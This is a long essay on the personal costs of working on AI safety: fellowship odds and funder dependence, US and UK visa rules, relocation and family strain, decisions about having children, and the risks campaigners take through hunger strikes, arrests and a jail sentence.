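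Job adverts also suggest that newcomers have few openings. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. Eleven adverts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. The count leaves out organisations without a public job feed and posts that are never advertised. Since unadvertised posts often go to people the employer already knows, the share of jobs open to newcomers may be even smaller than the count suggests.

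### Ten applications with a 5% chance each

Suppose a graduate applies to ten fellowships and has a 5% chance at each, close to the overall acceptance rate at MATS. If each result is independent of the others, her chance of ten rejections is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so she has about a 40% chance of at least one offer. She would need 14 applications for slightly better than even odds, and 45 for a 90% chance.

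An applicant's results at different programmes aren't independent, because she applies to each with the same degree and publications, and probably the same referees. If one programme rejects her for lack of research experience, the next will probably notice the same weakness. Applying to several mentors within one programme helps less than it seems, since at MATS in summer 2026 most applicants were out of the running before any mentor considered them.

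Suppose a fifth of applicants have a 17% chance at each programme and the rest have a 2% chance, so the average is still 5%. After ten applications, a strong applicant has an 84% chance of at least one offer, and a weaker one has 18%. Across all applicants the figure is about 32%, compared with 40% if everyone had a 5% chance, because more of the offers go to people who already have one.

In this model, each rejection also makes it less likely that the graduate is a strong applicant. That probability is 20% before she applies and about 4% after ten rejections, when her chance of getting into the eleventh programme is under 3%. An applicant who assumes her chance stays at 5% will keep applying for too long.

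The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out any improvement on her part. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Part of that gap is probably because people who came close last time have more reason to reapply. But some will have spent the year publishing or improving their coding, and a few may only have got better at filling in the application form.

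Rejection is also weak evidence about how good a researcher someone would be. MATS (2026) compared the applications of people it admitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In the three cohorts tested, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. Because these people had all been admitted, they differed less from one another than applicants as a whole did. Still, a programme with twenty applicants for every place will turn away many who would have done well.

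### Dependence on a few funders

Applicants' prospects are also linked because the same donors fund many of the programmes. MATS says it could not run its next programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. If a large donor cuts back, several fellowships may offer fewer places in the same year, just as more former fellows are applying for grants.

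The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* roughly estimates that the main donors gave about $554 million to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million of that, or 72%, though the total counts some money twice where one funder gives to another. Coefficient Giving's share should fall in 2026 even as its giving grows. The 2026 estimate, in an updated version of the list on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects publicly, is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of about $1.85 billion. Staff at AI companies and government institutes don't depend on these donors, since their employers pay them.

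Most of the money goes to organisations. Coefficient Giving's 226 listed grants averaged nearly $1.8 million each. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that groups such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

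Individuals have relied on much smaller funds. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for perhaps a year. The fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers now run large programmes, including grants for people changing careers. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million in 2026. An independent researcher who had planned to renew a grant from the old fund must now convince people who don't know her work.

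The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how quickly such support can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had opened that February and promised well over $100 million, much of it for reducing catastrophic risks, including those from AI. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX's bankruptcy managers later tried to recover some of the money the fund had already paid out.

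Somebody who had given up a job for a promised grant could therefore lose both, and even a grantee who had been paid might worry about having to return the money. A failure on that scale also hurts people who never took money from the fund, because its grantees turn to the remaining donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of a wild animal charity, who thinks effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder.

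Funding is much easier to find in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, and substantially more since. Anthropic's stock market listing in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and many employees will probably donate too. Only part of this will go to AI safety, because the donors also care about global health and animal welfare.

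Having more donors will protect grantees less if the donors' wealth depends on the same companies. A sharp fall in AI shares would leave Anthropic's founders and staff with less to give and reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's large stake in OpenAI. It could also affect Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a non-profit. The new money will also take time to arrive, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. That is too late for a researcher whose grant runs out in January.

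## Moving to another city, living apart from family and deciding about children

Many AI safety jobs are in a few cities, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, so a researcher who gets one may have to move. A single graduate who wants to live in California loses little by going, but someone with a husband who likes his job, a child at school and parents who need help may lose more by moving than by taking a pay cut.

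### Why the jobs are in a few cities

Safety teams at AI companies need access to unreleased models and to the people who train them, so they work where the companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London, where the UK government later set up AISI. People who want to change American law have to be near Congress. Training programmes and non-profits have gathered around these employers, several of them in Berkeley.

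Hiring strengthens the pattern. Employers care most about whether they or a trusted colleague have worked with a candidate, so someone who has spent three months in the same building has an advantage over an equally good applicant in Melbourne. Each person who moves for this reason makes the hub more useful to the next applicant and leaves one fewer colleague in their old city.

Moving is a personal cost of AI safety work only for people who would otherwise have stayed where they were or moved somewhere they liked better. Software engineers have been moving to San Francisco for decades, and some who now work on safety there would probably have moved anyway.

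### Visas for the United States

The usual visa for a foreign graduate with an American job offer is the H-1B, which the employer has to request. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university, according to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), a bulletin from the US immigration agency, USCIS. Universities and certain non-profit research organisations can hire outside this cap. A non-profit that mainly does AI safety research might qualify, but a campaign group probably wouldn't.

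Everyone else competes for a limited number of places. Since 27 February 2026 the selection has favoured higher-paid workers, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. So a researcher Anthropic wants to hire at $350,000 probably has better odds than one a non-profit wants to hire at $125,000.

Employers have also faced more than a year of uncertainty about the price of new H-1B visas. President Trump ordered a $100,000 charge for them in September 2025, and a judge upheld it that December. In June 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the policy behind the charge. Reuters' *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend that decision. A judge in California also ruled against the government for ignoring rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.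 Trump has since extended his order through 2027, but Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* notes that the courts were still blocking the charge.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is now trying to introduce a similar charge by regulation. In August 2026, its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* proposed adding $103,265 to every application under the cap, but DHS appears not to have made the rule final. The employer would normally pay, so the main risk to an applicant is that the employer won't make an offer. The fee would equal 83% of a year's salary for a non-profit hiring at $125,000, but 30% for a company paying $350,000.

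The applicant's own fees are modest. The State Department's *Fees for Visa Services* lists $205 for an H-1B visa and $315 for a professional visa open to Australians. Some consulates have begun charging another $250 when they approve a visa, according to Boston University's *Visa Integrity Fee*.

An H-1B worker's husband or wife can come on an H-4 visa but usually can't work at first. According to Bloomberg Government's *H-1B Spouses Sue Over End to Automatic Work Permit Renewals*, spouses can apply for a work permit only once the H-1B worker has completed the initial steps towards permanent residence. Those steps usually need the employer's help and can take more than a year. Until 2015, these spouses could not get work permits. DHS's *Employment Authorization for Certain H-4 Dependent Spouses* (2014), which proposed the change, acknowledged that the ban often caused families personal and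 economic hardship.

Even a spouse with a permit may have to stop working. The government used to automatically let people keep working for up to 540 days after a permit expired while it processed the renewal, but it has ended that extension. Spouses can't apply to renew until 180 days before the permit expires, so they can lose their jobs if the decision is slow. DHS's long-term agenda also includes a plan to remove some spouses' eligibility for permits. Outlook Business' *H-1B Spouse Work Permit at Risk* reports that DHS has not yet published a formal proposal and that existing permits remain valid.

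An unmarried partner doesn't qualify for an H-4 visa, so a couple who had not planned to marry may have to choose between a quick wedding and living apart.

Suppose a couple in Berlin each earn the equivalent of $90,000, and she accepts a Bay Area non-profit's offer of $200,000. If he goes with her and can't work, their joint income rises from $180,000 to $200,000 before tax, and paying $2,000 a month more in rent would more than cancel the gain. If he stays in Berlin and keeps his job, they earn $290,000 between them but have to pay for two homes and flights to see each other. They would be better off financially living apart, at least until he can get a work permit.

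### Visas for the United Kingdom

The UK charges the applicant much more but treats partners better. For people applying from abroad, the standard fee for a Skilled Worker visa is £819 for a stay of up to three years and £1,618 for a longer one, according to the government's list of charges, *How much it costs*. Most applicants also pay a healthcare surcharge of £1,035 per year of the visa.

The main alternative is the Global Talent visa, for leaders and potential leaders in research, digital technology and the arts. It doesn't require a job offer, so it can suit an independent researcher, but most applicants need an approved organisation to endorse them. *Apply for the Global Talent visa* lists a fee of £766 plus the same surcharge. A partner pays the same as the main applicant on either visa.

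| Visa and length of stay | One adult | Couple |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled Worker, two years | £2,889 | £5,778 |
| Skilled Worker, five years | £6,793 | £13,586 |
| Global Talent, two years | £2,836 | £5,672 |
| Global Talent, five years | £5,941 | £11,882 |

Applicants must pay these sums upfront. For a couple on a single salary of £65,000, the five-year Skilled Worker total is about a fifth of a year's pay before tax. Some employers cover the cost. In January 2026 the government promised to refund the fees of selected recruits in advanced technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Seeks to Ease Global Talent Visas as Reeves Heads to Davos* (2026). In August, according to Erdoğan's *Global Talent Visa Expansion*, the government also allowed more than 100 research companies to support foreign researchers through a Global Talent route previously limited to other organisations.

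Partners on either visa can take almost any job from the day they arrive. Unmarried partners can qualify if the couple have been together for at least two years. According to *Skilled Worker visa*, the government's guidance for families, couples who can't live together because they work or study in different places can qualify too. They have to prove their commitment, for instance by showing that they talk regularly, support each other financially and take holidays together. Keeping records of visits could help a couple who expect to spend a year apart.

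Since July 2025, people who start a job that the government classes as "medium skilled" usually can't bring a partner or other family. Research posts should be unaffected, but some administrative jobs at AI safety organisations may fall into this group.

Visa rules can also restrict visits home. If someone applies from inside the UK to extend a Global Talent visa and leaves the country before the decision arrives, usually within eight weeks, the government will treat the application as withdrawn. A researcher whose mother falls ill during that time may have to choose between seeing her and keeping the right to stay. In the US, Brown Immigration Law advises H-1B workers to consult a lawyer before they travel abroad.

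### Housing and remote work

Rents in the hubs are high, which is probably one reason Kairos pays more in the Bay Area than elsewhere. Competition for staff may be another. Some programmes, such as MATS, provide housing, but when the fellowship ends, fellows have to pay Berkeley rents while looking for work.

Many people share a house, which keeps the rent down. The housemates are often people from the same field, because newcomers meet few others.

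Remote work avoids the visa and the rent. SPAR runs its part-time research projects online, and an independent researcher can live wherever the funder allows. Joining an established team remotely is harder. Nine in the morning in San Francisco is five in the afternoon in London, so colleagues keeping ordinary office hours in the two cities never overlap. Someone in Sydney shares three of those hours with San Francisco in December but only one in July, and none on their Monday, when it is still Sunday in California. Remote staff also miss the casual conversations through which people hear about jobs and find someone to recommend them.

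### Staying in Australia or New Zealand

The most detailed evidence about people far from the hubs comes from a 2024 survey in Australia and New Zealand. To improve local support for people in AI safety, its organiser first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, then grouped the obstacles they mentioned into 15 barriers and added two questions about loneliness and self-doubt. In the survey, 37 people rated how much each barrier had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

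A lack of well-paid local jobs had the highest average score, at 3.11. A lack of mentoring was almost level at 3.03, a difference of three points in total across all 37 people. Uncertainty about how much more they needed to learn came third at 2.72, and a lack of local contacts scored 2.33.

The 13 people interested in policy found the job shortage worse than the 21 interested in technical work (3.46 versus 2.81). They also had more trouble with money (2.92 versus 1.90). The technical group's biggest problem was finding a mentor.

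Of the 36 people who answered the question about loneliness, 24 had sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, two always had, and ten rarely or never had. The organiser found many of the interviews a little sad and began looking into opening shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne. One reader of the results had spent about three years in places with little or no effective altruism community. A regular online group had helped, but time zones made it difficult, and it helped much less than meeting people in person.

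The survey is small and more than two years old, and its organiser had no training in statistics or social science. More than half of the respondents (20 of 37) did not yet work in the field, which helps explain why jobs came top. It also makes the loneliness hard to interpret, because someone who has spent a year applying for jobs alone may feel cut off in London too, and nobody put the same questions to a group in a hub. There seems to be no newer survey of the region, so it is unclear whether the field's growth since 2024 has created more jobs there.

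### Living among colleagues in the Bay Area

People who do move to the Bay Area can have the opposite problem. In August 2026 a participant in the Generator Residency, a summer placement at Constellation, published an essay about what happens to people after they join the field. The writer found it easy to live, work and have lunch with people in AI safety, attend events with them in the evening and spend weekends with friends from the same circle.

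The writer enjoyed much of this. An unusual career feels less lonely when the people nearby understand the reasons for it, and much useful work probably starts in such conversations. But a few months there also changed whom the writer talked to and which career choices seemed reasonable. One colleague was bothered to discover that he had picked up other people's gestures and speech rhythms so clearly that someone else could tell whom he had been imitating.

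Some people can't get away from the subject of AI safety. The essay describes a resident who arrived with good connections and a near-certain plan to change careers, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. The burnout seemed to have causes besides workload. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI safety over lunch, at home and at parties.

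When colleagues, housemates and friends are the same people, one setback can also do more damage. Someone may fall out with a manager who is close to her housemates, or her contract may end and she may lose her visa and her daily company in the same month. She is then likely to need her old friends at home, but she may not have called them for a year.

A single summer at one research centre is weak evidence about thousands of people. The writer acknowledged that Constellation and the residency are intense, that other demanding fields may be much the same, and that the problem may be smaller than it looked from there. Experienced professionals may notice it more than people who joined at 19, because they have other workplaces to compare it with. The writer thought some would find the closeness exciting and others a little cult-like.

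### Partners who live apart

Living apart and disagreeing are separate losses. A couple can stay close while living on different continents, and parents who see their son every Sunday may still think he is throwing his life away. People who live near each other and never quarrel can also grow apart because they have less and less to talk about.

Couples in this field have particular reasons to live apart. A partner who gives up a job to follow someone on a ten-week fellowship may have to move again before finding a new job. If the fellow's next job is on an H-1B visa, their spouse may be unable to work at all. The Generator essay mentions a move that doesn't suit a partner as one of the ordinary reasons a promising career change goes wrong.

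Very few people seem to have written publicly about a long-distance relationship or a partner's refusal to move for AI safety work. Such an account would also reveal the partner's private life, so the lack of stories doesn't mean that these situations are rare. No study measures separation or divorce among people who work on AI risk.

It probably matters a good deal whether a couple know when the separation will end. A fellowship has an end date, but someone who goes from a fellowship to an extension and then to a grant may tell her partner three times that they will be apart for only a few more months.

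### Parents, old friends and former colleagues

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Spencer Greenberg, Luisa Rodriguez said that she and other people who work on global problems such as AI have many friends and relatives who don't understand why they think these problems are so large, or don't care enough to change their own behaviour.

The Generator essay suggests that this is often a mistake, because people can disagree about several different things. A relative may not believe the danger is real. She may believe in it but distrust the organisations working on it, or trust them but feel uncomfortable with their social world. She may also have none of these objections and still think her son has made a bad decision.

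A mother who thinks AI could kill everyone can still be appalled that her daughter has left university. She may want to know how her daughter will pay the rent and whether the university would take her back, and more evidence about AI won't reassure her. A former colleague may take the danger seriously but think the new employer is badly run. An old friend may respect the work but find the person doing it more intense and harder to talk to.

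These relatives and friends are sometimes right. They knew the person before the career change, so they may notice changes that newer friends can't. They can also test the person's reasoning from outside a group that shares many assumptions. Someone who stops talking to them loses that check as well as their company. But they may dislike the change simply because it took someone they loved to another country.

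The essay's writer planned to study these relationships through SPAR in autumn 2026 by interviewing people in AI safety about specific experiences, such as explaining a career change, moving to the Bay Area or having a conversation that went badly. Where possible, the writer would also interview their relatives, partners, friends and former colleagues. The writer planned to produce a practical guide and a short summary, and was prepared to conclude that most relationships were fine if the first ten interviews suggested so. The project does not appear to have published results yet. About twenty interviews could show how such difficulties arise, but not how common they are.

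### Reasons to put off having children

Rodriguez also mentioned that some people in the field have to decide whether to have children in the next few years, delay having them, or give up the idea, because those years could be the most important of their careers. A commenter on LessWrong similarly reasoned that the choice depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce AI risk and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work, and said that both were true in their own case.

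Short timelines strengthen this argument because they make each year of work now seem more valuable and shorten the wait. A 29-year-old who expects the decisive period to be over in four years can plan to have a child at 33. Another commenter thought that people with fairly short timelines could probably still have a child afterwards.

The plan to wait fails if the forecast is wrong. The Harvard essayist shortened a forecast and then lengthened it again, and other people will probably revise theirs too. Somebody who waits for the outcome to become clear may feel each year that it is only two years away. A person of 29 has time to be wrong about this, but a woman of 38 who waits four years may lose the chance to have a biological child.

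Other people hesitate to have children because they fear for the child. One commenter felt that the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future, which they found hard to offer. A delay caused by long hours, a distant partner or insecure income is a cost of the work, but this fear is not.

### Reasons to go ahead

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, a parent who expects AI to transform the world, asks whether having children is fair to them. She points out that earlier generations faced the same question. In the 1980s, a couple asked their priest whether it was right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war. They had the child, who later became Wise's friend.

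The comparison with the nuclear threat of the 1980s is helpful but doesn't settle whether to have children now. People who had children then look wise because there was no nuclear war. The comparison does show that a serious danger can last for decades without coming to pass, and that people who waited for it to end before having children would have waited too long.

Wise also worries about being wrong. Many religious groups have mistakenly expected the world to end, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot who fails to prepare my children" for a fairly normal future. Even a parent who foresaw factories in 1750 would have been too early in deciding not to teach a child shoemaking. Because she is uncertain, she takes both an ordinary future and a strange one seriously.

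Other parents stress how good the future might be. One parent didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seemed possible, partly because she wouldn't need to work. At the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk over the next decade, a child born today has about a 90% chance of escaping it. This argument won't persuade people who put the danger at 80%.

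There is also a case for having children sooner because of AI. One argument in the same LessWrong discussion was that looking after a child is hardest at the start, while the rewards grow with time. Parents who expect the world to change soon would therefore do better to get through the early years first, since they may later need their attention for other things and an older child needs less of it. The argument is weaker if everything ends within three years, because the parents will have had the sleepless nights and missed most of the rewards.

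### Leaving AI out of the decision

Some people think forecasts about AI should have little influence on whether to have children. In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a LessWrong thread, one participant wasn't convinced that timelines were relevant, and suggested that some people were just copying the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk. The participant also expected no superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for at least 30 years. That forecast is much harder to defend at the end of 2026, but the warning about copying someone else's views doesn't depend on it.

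*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues more generally that predictions about technology should be discounted heavily, perhaps so heavily that they hardly count. Even carefully designed medical and psychological trials often fail when other researchers repeat them, and predictions about technology have a much worse record. The essay adds that nobody knows the odds of human extinction.

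However, not knowing the odds is a poor reason to treat them as low. A couple who can't tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 50% still face a risk that most people would want to consider. The argument works better as advice against irreversible decisions. Someone who decides never to have children because of a forecast can't undo that decision at 55, whereas someone who has a child will still have had that child even if they turn out to have been too optimistic about AI.

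One way to use the forecasts without being ruled by them is to break the fear into steps. A commenter in another discussion argued that a duty not to have children would arise only if AGI arrived during the child's life, was neither safe nor friendly, and made the child's world much worse. Suppose someone puts the first at 90%, the chance that such an AI would be dangerous at 40%, and the chance that this would make the child's life not worth having at 50%. The combined chance is then 18%. Breaking the fear into steps doesn't reduce the danger, and someone who is pessimistic about each step will get a high number, but it can help people see which belief matters most to their decision. Often it is the last one. A child who has eight happy years before a catastrophe may still have had a life worth living, and two parents who agree about AI can disagree about that.

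Working on AI risk can make the ordinary questions about having children harder, even for couples who leave AI out of the decision. They may be deciding while on a six-month contract, in a city where neither has a parent nearby to help.

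## What campaigners and protesters take on

Campaigning against AI development rarely requires a move to another city. PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to halt work on the most powerful AI systems, has groups in more than 15 countries, and volunteers can hand out leaflets or write to politicians wherever they live. But campaigners face other problems that most researchers avoid. Many are unpaid, and they have to be visible to have any effect, so employers, clients and relatives find out what they think. Some also risk arrest by blocking doors, or their health by going on hunger strike.

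Campaigners may also find it hard to get other jobs in AI later. A safety researcher who loses faith in the work still has skills and publications that AI companies want, but a campaigner who has spent two years calling those companies reckless has probably lost the chance of a job at one. Non-profits that rely on the companies' cooperation may hesitate to hire her too. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

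Being visible can harm even campaigners who never break the law. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes compare the problem to fund management. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market, but one who loses money alone also loses clients. Someone who warns early that AI may kill everyone similarly takes a risk that few others share. Volunteers who work in law and risk management often tell PauseAI about this pressure.

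### PauseAI and its budget

In 2023 Joep Meindertsma stopped going to work at the company he co-owned. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), he founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht that May, and its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Only a handful of people came. A co-owner can probably stop working more safely than an employee, because he keeps his share of the business while he is away.

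Meindertsma now sits on PauseAI's board. The group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had worked in deep learning for about ten years before working full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay. He hasn't said what he would otherwise have earned. A software engineer on $200,000 a year would give up $400,000 over the same period, nearly as much as the engineer in the earlier example loses over five years by moving to a non-profit.

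PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, excluding PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Anthropic would pay two alignment researchers more than that in one year at the bottom of its advertised salary range. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive and had enough money to last until October. That would have to cover a chief executive, two directors and two conferences a year, so the three salaries must average less than $100,000. With $1 million a year, the group would hire a fundraiser so that it was "never again one grant away from closing". It is unclear how much the appeal raised.

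The national groups have even less. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year on all its staff and activities, according to Miller, who wrote an appeal on its behalf. A researcher on the higher of AISI's pay packages earns nearly as much. The international organisation had paid all of PauseAI UK's costs but could do so only until the end of June 2026. The French group is more secure because it has over a hundred paying members and employs its own staff.

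Some volunteers receive a small stipend. In an appeal for 2026, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to fund ten of them, or €2,100 each. Over a year, that is €175 a month, which might cover train fares but not rent. Full-time campaigning is therefore open mainly to people with savings, a pension or a partner who earns.

### Hunger strikes

At least five people have held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices since September 2025. Going without food for weeks can cause lasting injury or death.

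Guido Reichstadter held the longest hunger strike, outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He left a letter asking the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting, and planned to continue until Amodei agreed, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He also wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI and to use its resources to end the race through international negotiations. He stopped after 30 days. Morgan (2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded.

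A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he called on the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He ended his strike before the middle of the month, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Sheremet carried on, but the London strike ended before Reichstadter's.

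Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. The main demand is that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Callender was still on strike on 2 December, the tenth day. A second protester, Sky Parker, had joined for a planned four days, and several other people sat with Callender at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

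Callender promised to end the hunger strike if any one of eight published conditions was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them. Anthropic could meet one by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, and another by halting AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Two others depend on governments. The rest include Callender's health falling below limits set in advance, and a decision that the time would be better spent on something else. Reichstadter had tied his strike to a decision by Amodei, so unless Amodei agreed, he could stop only by giving up on his demand. Callender can stop for health reasons without breaking a promise, though the limits are self-imposed and may be hard to keep to after weeks without food.

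### Arrests and a jail sentence

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). A police lieutenant said that officers would release the four with a ticket and a court date. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

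Police in New York arrested at least four more people that day at the Nasdaq stock exchange. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a protest mainly about the danger to ordinary people's retirement savings, so those arrests are weak evidence of what people risk to prevent a catastrophe.

An earlier blockade led to a jail sentence. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on AI as capable as humans, chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of them. The police said they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. In June 2026, the San Francisco District Attorney announced in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* that a jury had convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, on four counts, including trespassing and unlawful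 assembly.

Kaufmyn is a retired teacher in her late sixties who worked at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she was due to serve seven of them, starting on 14 August. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. That is more than three weeks of full-time work. Democracy Now!, which interviewed her from jail, said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

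Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was prepared to serve time if it helped spread the warning, so her sentence was a sacrifice by the definition used here. Other people would lose more from the same sentence. A retired teacher doesn't need to pass an employer's background check, but a 22-year-old who hopes to work for a government might. A foreign researcher may have to declare even an arrest when she next applies for a visa.

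Peaceful campaigners can also suffer for other people's actions. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old accused of the attack had posted on PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but reporters still questioned both groups about their methods. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI with someone he had met through PauseAI, because both wanted to use civil disobedience.

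### Whether costly protest works

Supporters of hunger strikes and blockades argue that these actions are stronger evidence of sincerity than words are. Anyone can say that AI may kill everyone, but few people would go hungry or to jail for a belief they didn't hold. Suppose a passer-by thinks there is an even chance that a protester means what he says. If sincere people are 100 times as likely as insincere ones to fast for a month, seeing him do it should raise her estimate to about 99%.

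A campaigner's fast shows a sceptic what he believes, but not whether he is right. If he has read the same public research as everyone else, his sincerity gives her no new evidence about AI. A company researcher who resigns in protest may give her some, because he has seen things that outsiders haven't. Reichstadter had also fasted for two weeks in 2022 to demand that a Florida mayor declare a climate emergency. The sceptic could conclude that he makes sacrifices for causes, and learn little about the risk from AI.

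Conviction also explains less of people's willingness to take risks than it seems to. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. The main difference between those who went and those who withdrew was not how strongly they believed, but whether they had friends who were going and experience of earlier campaigns. Kaufmyn likewise joined Stop AI after meeting two of its founders at a protest about another issue.

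Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected to the 2025 hunger strikes on other grounds. One argued that a hunger strike can work by forcing its target to give in or by attracting public attention. This critic ruled out the first and thought the second very unlikely, since AI safety was not about to become a popular issue and only people who already agreed would notice. The critic saw the strike as closer to self-harm than to protest, and thought publicity might lead others to copy it. Another participant thought such critics were too confident. They had reviewed the evidence on large non-violent protests and put the chance that these work at about 90%, but were unsure whether this applied to hunger strikes.

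The critic was right about the companies. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind is known to have granted any of the strikers' demands. Trazzi said a colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis, but Hassabis did not publicly make the promise Trazzi had asked for during the strike. In 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. By then its own staff, politicians and several serious incidents were pushing in the same direction, so there is no good reason to credit the strikes.

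The critic was too pessimistic about publicity. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the 2025 strikes, and technology sites and the local press have reported on Callender's, so news of the strikes reached readers outside effective altruism. Public interest in AI risk also grew enormously within a year, though mostly for other reasons. The huge response to Coxon's resignation post suggests that a well-timed statement by an insider can reach far more people than a month-long hunger strike.

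The fear that others would imitate the strike also proved reasonable. Trazzi acted in support of Reichstadter, Sheremet joined Trazzi, and a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that she might start a strike of her own. Supporters would count this as success because they want more people to act. But each new striker risks serious harm, and so far the companies have been able to ignore them.

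Politicians have responded more clearly to ordinary lobbying. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Another, Brando Benifei, suggested extending Europe's code of practice for AI companies to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. These examples come from a fundraising appeal, so they are probably among the group's best. Still, Bricmont's request suggests that politicians look for wide public support, which one person's suffering can't demonstrate. PauseAI says it uses protests to show how many people care, and its London march that month drew about 300.

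In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) describes his appeal alongside Kaufmyn's imprisonment, but Sanders made it before she went to jail, and he cited recent incidents and the danger of misuse rather than protesters.

Stop AI had also hoped to use the courtroom. Its public defender had Altman served with a subpoena on stage in November 2025, and the group said the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people considered the threat of extinction. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. It had to decide whether she had broken the law by blocking the doors, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the jurors agreed with her about AI.

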